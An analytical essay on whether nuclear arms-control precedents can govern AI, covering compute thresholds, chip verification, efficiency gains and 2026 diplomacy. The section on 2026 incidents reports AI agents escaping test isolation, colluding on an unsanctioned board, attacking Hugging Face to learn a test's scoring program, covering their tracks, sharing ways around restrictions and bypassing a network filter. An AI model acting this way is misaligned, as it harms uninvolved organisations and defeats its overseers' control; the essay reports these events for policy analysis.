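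Satellites can see the large power lines and cooling equipment that a data centre needs for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If each chip also needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts to finish in the same time, and would fit into an ordinary building.

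Enrichment plants can also be hard to find, as Iran showed by burying one at Fordow. But enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can detect long after the work has stopped, while a chip used to train a banned model leaves no such trace unless it was built to keep a record.

**Inventories.** Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a register of them has no measurement error. But the register may be incomplete, since companies bought a great many chips before anyone proposed to track them. If the world held 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could trace all but 1%, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, although a cheat would still have to bring them together and connect them.

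For chips on the register, inspectors could use random samples, though detecting smaller violations would require much larger samples. If a country has declared a million chips and 29,000 of them were used in a banned run, checking the stored fingerprints on about 80 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used. For the same chance, inspectors would have to check about 720 chips if the run used 3,200, and about 7,900 if it used 290.

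Chips are also more like centrifuges than fissile material, because they make the dangerous product but aren't part of it. A training run produces a set of files, which a government can copy abroad before any inspector arrives. Using the model widely still requires chips, so controlling them would have some value even after the files were copied.

An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched for a power station or for a bomb, but training an AI model to write software looks the same from outside as training one to attack networks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Nobody has a comparable instrument that shows in advance whether an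 AI model will do harm.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the technology itself never determined where nuclear limits were drawn. Governments disputed where peaceful use ended, and they adopted the rules they could agree on, even when stricter ones were available. The IAEA's figure for the plutonium in one bomb is likewise a planning convention. A FLOP threshold for AI would also be a convention, but it would go out of date much faster.

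### A threshold that moves

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 3,200 in two years. The amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes. Even if a good designer needs only half the plutonium in the IAEA's figure, the requirement has halved only once in eighty years of weapons design.

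| Training run today (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed two years later for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 32,000 |

The threefold rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly improvement of about 2.8-fold, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Across that range, the run that takes 29,000 chips today would need between 1,000 and 8,800 in two years. Their data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

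If training efficiency tripled each year, the draft treaty's 10²⁴ cap would no longer keep developers from matching DeepSeek-V3 after one year. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. No nuclear treaty restricts research in this way. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare their research on the nuclear fuel cycle but lets them continue it. Inspectors looking for banned mathematical research would also have no equivalent of a centrifuge hall to visit.

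The draft also lets its technical body adjust the thresholds, and Baker recommends updating them as methods improve. Lowering the thresholds might work for a few years, but each reduction brings in more sites. The draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is already very low. By the estimate in its notes, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit into two servers, would reach it in about a week. At the slower speed assumed here, they would take 18 days.

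Slow negotiations would make the problem worse. The NPT took more than four and a half years to get from the first American draft to entry into force. If the computing needed for a given model fell threefold each year, it would fall about 150-fold in that time. A cap on computing might slow that decline, though, if researchers find many of their better methods through large experiments that the cap would forbid.

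### Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives the most systematic reason to expect that AI will be harder to control than nuclear technology. It compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons on two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, because a treaty needs closer monitoring when the two look alike. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see much more than what they came to check.

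| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements that may need intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

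Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so a treaty needed inspectors inside the plants. Because nuclear technology has few uses, the inspectors learned little there about a country's tanks, ships or air bases. When West German officials objected to inspection in 1967, they did not mention any danger to their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb.

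By the 1970s, many satellites and spacecraft could serve peaceful or military purposes, and the armed forces depended on them for much of their work. American officials thought that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons would take on-site inspection, which they were unwilling to accept because it might have revealed the most sensitive parts of the American military to the Soviets. The two governments never agreed on a ban, although they accepted elaborate missile inspections in the same years.

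Vaynman and Volpe place AI, along with anti-satellite weapons, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. That seems right for AI as a whole, but a treaty could cover only part of it. If a treaty capped all large training runs, nobody would have to distinguish military from civilian use. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would similarly have banned national uranium mines, whatever their purpose. However, a cap would also forbid valuable civilian work.

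The second problem is harder to avoid. One large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an air force, and none of them wants a foreign inspector near its data. A method that revealed only whether the operator had complied would help a good deal. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately hold monitoring technology constant, so their theory does not rule out such a method. Their pessimism would be wrong if chip-based checks like those Baker describes could work against a determined government, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

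Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour where states can't verify limits on what others possess. Governments might agree not to use AI against power grids, for example, and watch for the effects. The 1963 test ban worked this way for explosions in the air. But others can respond only after the damage is done, and people worried about superintelligence may consider that too late.

### Four differences and the replies to them

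Zaidi and Dafoe defend the study of nuclear history but list several ways AI differs from the bomb, four of which bear directly on whether a treaty could work.

Governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies are building frontier AI and will probably continue regardless of what governments do. This difference matters less for a treaty than it appears, because a treaty binds states, which can in turn bind companies. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants under rules that protect commercial secrets.

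Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees private control as a reason for oversight. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president and Congress can remove one. The head of an AI company makes decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, and answers mainly to investors. Nuclear-armed states also guard their weapons closely, while AI companies earn money by distributing their models as widely as they can. Gibbons considers models much harder to control than warheads, and cites the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 as an example. A treaty would therefore need rules on security and release as well as training.

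AI is also worth much more to the economy than nuclear power. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as Kahn and Horowitz point out, whereas businesses can use AI for almost anything. A narrow treaty would leave most of these uses alone. Countries that gave up the bomb under the NPT kept their power stations, and countries under a cap could keep using the models they had. But this argument is weaker for the most advanced models, because companies expect to earn the most from those, whereas electricity companies never needed a bomb.

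The third difference is that the danger from AI is harder to see. The world knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while some of AI's accident risks still strike people as "fantastic seeming", in Zaidi and Dafoe's words. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that recent cases of models leaving their test environments are too remote from most people's experience to sustain political pressure for oversight. Yet the visible disaster at Hiroshima did not lead to inspection. The control talks failed within a few years, while Latin America accepted safeguards after a crisis in which no nuclear weapon went off.

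Finally, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage. Extra warheads, by contrast, add little once a country has a secure second strike, and this helped the superpowers accept limits in 1972. Their argument is a strong objection to any treaty that relies on rivals feeling they have enough. But having enough restrained the superpowers less than the theory implies, since both went on adding thousands of warheads after reaching that point.

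A steady rise in a technology's value can even make a deal easier, if no single step is decisive. Kahn and Horowitz argue that any nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, whereas the value of AI grows gradually with its performance. In the numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model, if a weapon let its owner expect 7 out of 10 in a conflict, a deal required a 29% chance of catching each attempt to build it. If the owner could expect only 5.5, the deal would hold even if nobody ever caught an attempt. By the same reasoning, a small secret lead in AI might be tolerable. Superintelligence would be different if it gave the first country to build it a lasting advantage, and people have proposed the strictest treaties for that case.

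### The critics' alternatives

Critics in 2025 and 2026 also objected to how people use the nuclear record. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that the analogy credits the nuclear order with successes that had other causes. Taiwan, South Korea and Libya gave up their programmes under foreign pressure, and Switzerland decided that the bomb cost too much. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992. The absence of nuclear war also owed a lot to luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the United States sent nuclear-armed fighters to escort it home.

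Much of this is fair, but it weakens the case for copying the IAEA more than the case for inspection, because a state can pressure another more effectively when it knows what the other is doing. A larger problem follows from Robichaud's article in *Asterisk*, which argues that few countries have the bomb mainly because most considered the disadvantages and decided against it. Few governments are likely to decide against advanced AI.

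The analogy can also encourage racing, even when people use it to argue for restraint, because their audience may think of the race to build the bomb instead. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". McNamara observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that leaders often treat AI as an arms race in which countries that fall behind will lose their standing as great powers.

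Hatz replies that researchers do not need the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives them terms for describing rivalry, examples of what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously discussed radical plans. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it gives little support for copying a particular institution.

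Kahn and Horowitz would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets common safety standards, national authorities certify aircraft and airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities. If a country's oversight falls short, other countries may restrict its airlines. This system does not depend on keeping aircraft scarce, and it can include private companies. It suits ordinary AI safety problems, such as testing a model before hospitals use it, better than nuclear safeguards do.

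The ICAO model fits less well when a government wants the dangerous capability. States cooperate on air safety because nobody gains from a crash, and a crash is hard to conceal. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, does not apply to military aircraft, and it lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the others. Zaidi and Dafoe regard aviation as the next best precedent after nuclear energy, but they are referring to attempts between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control because of the threat from bombers. Those attempts failed, and the civil standards succeeded partly because they did not cover military aviation.

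Fujimoto and Benz, who take nuclear arms control as their model, think it may be too early for AI treaties because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic law can hinder international cooperation, as the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did. But international nuclear safeguards start from each state's own accounts of its nuclear material, and a government without a register of its chips could not make a comparable declaration for AI.

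## 2026: AI incidents and the first responses of states

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. By the end of September, the White House had reached a voluntary safety agreement with six companies, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step gave any state the right to check on another.

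### What the agents did

METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, adds that the agents then covered their tracks. He also reports that in the spring, OpenAI's agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted about 18,000 times, partly to share ways around their restrictions.

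Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Ten days later Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.

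The direct harm seems to have been modest. The agents broke into systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in a test, but the accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage to physical infrastructure. Governments should worry more that two leading developers failed to keep their agents isolated, and that one of them took a week to recognise its own agents' work. Most of what the public knows is self-reported by the companies.

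### Pauses and a voluntary accord

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, and it shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

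Nearly 1,400 people at leading AI companies asked for more than that in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter of the United Nations Foundation. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development worldwide, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

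On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls. It had few dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
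- By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce technical controls, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The promise about unexpected access addresses the kind of failure that occurred in July. But breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, and an auditor hired by a company has only the access the company grants. The White House statement doesn't say whether the public or any other government will see the results.

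### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union already had stronger powers under its AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also assess the risks and report serious incidents.

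Unlike the NPT's compulsory inspections, the EU AI Act's rules apply to the leading developers. Few of those developers are in the EU, but it can examine American models because American companies want to sell in Europe. Because this power depends on access to the European market, a company can avoid the rules by staying out, and the EU has less power over a model still in training than over one already on sale. The Act also exempts military AI.

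| Response | Legally binding? | Whom it covers | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | No | The company itself | Self-reporting |
| White House accord | No | Six American companies | An auditor whom each company hires |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | The two governments | Consultation |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | All UN members | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Companies that supply models in the EU | Independent verification |
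| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Governments, and companies to an extent each state chooses | Self-reporting |

The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collects evidence, and every country can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

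Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September raised AI, but their proposals differed widely. As [Re]Group Playbook reports, Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Britain wanted global principles, and Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reports. More than 30 countries supported a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should remain under human direction and control.

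Some countries also distrust safety rules. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way of denying them access. Some feared another NPT. She now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety, but they are still far from agreeing on who would inspect whom.

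### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first formal dialogue on AI between the two countries. It was held within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

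On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to hold another round of talks in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

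EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the incident channel did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In July, OpenAI did not recognise its agents until a week after their attack ended. If similar agents had attacked a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing before then. A useful channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies monitor their agents and report quickly.

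Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered the launch of any "major military operation". That is much narrower, since a commander could approve an operation and leave every choice of target to software. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, but mentions no specific military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

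The governments then confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is not clear whether they met or, if so, what they agreed.

### Why analysts call these steps confidence-building

War on the Rocks calls the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures because they do not restrain either country's AI development, do not change the balance of power, and include no means of verification or enforcement.

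Such measures can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks. Barack Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Routine reporting also makes changes easier to notice, because if one side always reports a certain kind of incident and then stops, the other has reason to ask why.

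The American and Chinese militaries already have a routine of this kind for ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai in November to review the year's encounters under their agreed rules of behaviour, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). AI would be harder to cover because a government may not know that an AI system caused an incident, whereas two captains can see each other's ships.

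Governments can drop voluntary measures when relations are worst. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it runs through the trade talks, so a quarrel over chips could interrupt it.

### No treaty on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, had a longer history and more support. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one within a year.

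The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains undecided.

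Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), while campaigners called it an empty agreement. The campaigners have the better evidence for now, because any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and those that objected in November can do so again. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention's last protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives after a war.

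Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere by majority vote. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for a treaty. But a treaty written that way would bind only the states that joined, as the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons does.

### Why those ahead resist

American officials give two main reasons for not slowing down, rivalry with China and money. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argued that American models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). On money, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also rejects "any form of globalist regulation", but in the same weeks he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. His position therefore leaves room for a small agreement but hardly any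 for foreign inspectors.

China's public position is friendlier to international rules. It supports the dialogue and human control of AI, and it objects to American limits on chips. This position also serves China's interests because it is behind, and equal restraint would slow the leader. A freeze at current levels, however, would preserve the American advantage. In its latest five-year plan, Beijing still tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, so its support for safety talks does not show that it wants to stop competing.

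The chip dispute worsened on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue their services. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to over a year if it lost all overseas computing. The rule is legally binding and gives American officials information about who uses large amounts of computing, but it lets the United States oversee its rival without accepting any oversight itself.

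Companies face a similar conflict. Amodei wants rules, but he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China before Chinese developers overtake them. Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 32 months. If both countries slowed equally, neither would lose ground, but each would need a way to verify that the other had slowed.

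Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be large enough in practice. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models are consistently months behind on general tests, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up, often citing advantages that do little for the most capable models. If she is right, a wider lead won't make Washington more willing to slow down, and it may give Beijing a reason to refuse an agreement, since that would preserve a larger gap. Amodei's argument is still a sound reason for a company not to stop alone for long.

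### How fast models improve compared with treaties

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, it was at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the more recent doubling time at about four months.

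| Process | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, from the Moscow talks to entry into force (1963) | 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| The new mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| INF Treaty, from the resumption of talks to entry into force (1985–1988) | 39 | 48-fold | 860-fold |
| NPT, from the first American draft to entry into force (1965–1970) | 55 | 230-fold | 14,000-fold |

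The larger numbers are too uncertain to treat as forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, a 230-fold increase would mean tasks that take a person almost two working years, while a 14,000-fold increase would mean more than a century of work. A three-month difference in the doubling time produces that entire range. The tasks measured are also mostly self-contained software tasks, so a model can do well on them and still fail at messier work.

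Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows steady growth with no sign of an explosion. It combines many tests into one score, which rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, estimates the recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, the score would rise by 64 to 69 points in the time it took to conclude the NPT, more than one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and Astra. On either measure, a treaty drafted for today's models would probably apply to quite different ones by the time it took effect.

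### Has AI had its Cuban Missile Crisis?

The comparison has some merit. The agreement on an incident channel came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while the Moscow-Washington hotline took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The White House accord addresses the same failure, and leading executives publicly supported slowing down.

But the sequence alone doesn't show that the incidents caused the diplomacy. Trump and Xi were discussing AI in May, two months before the attack, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails in late September. Khalid also notes that neither the wiki episode nor the attack on Hugging Face involved a Chinese model or laboratory, so Beijing could regard both as American carelessness. No government in July 2026 had reason to believe, as Kennedy and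 Khrushchev did in October 1962, that it might be at nuclear war within days.

A less familiar event may be a closer parallel. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over false intelligence that an AI system had produced. If that account is right, the incident was far more dangerous than anything the agents did at Hugging Face. But leaders and voters can respond only to dangers they know about, and this one has had much less public attention.

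Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council research institute in Washington, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or prolong a war, and which decisions must stay with people. The two governments have not yet done this in the Shenzhen understanding, and the incidents of 2026 have so far put little pressure on them to finish that work.
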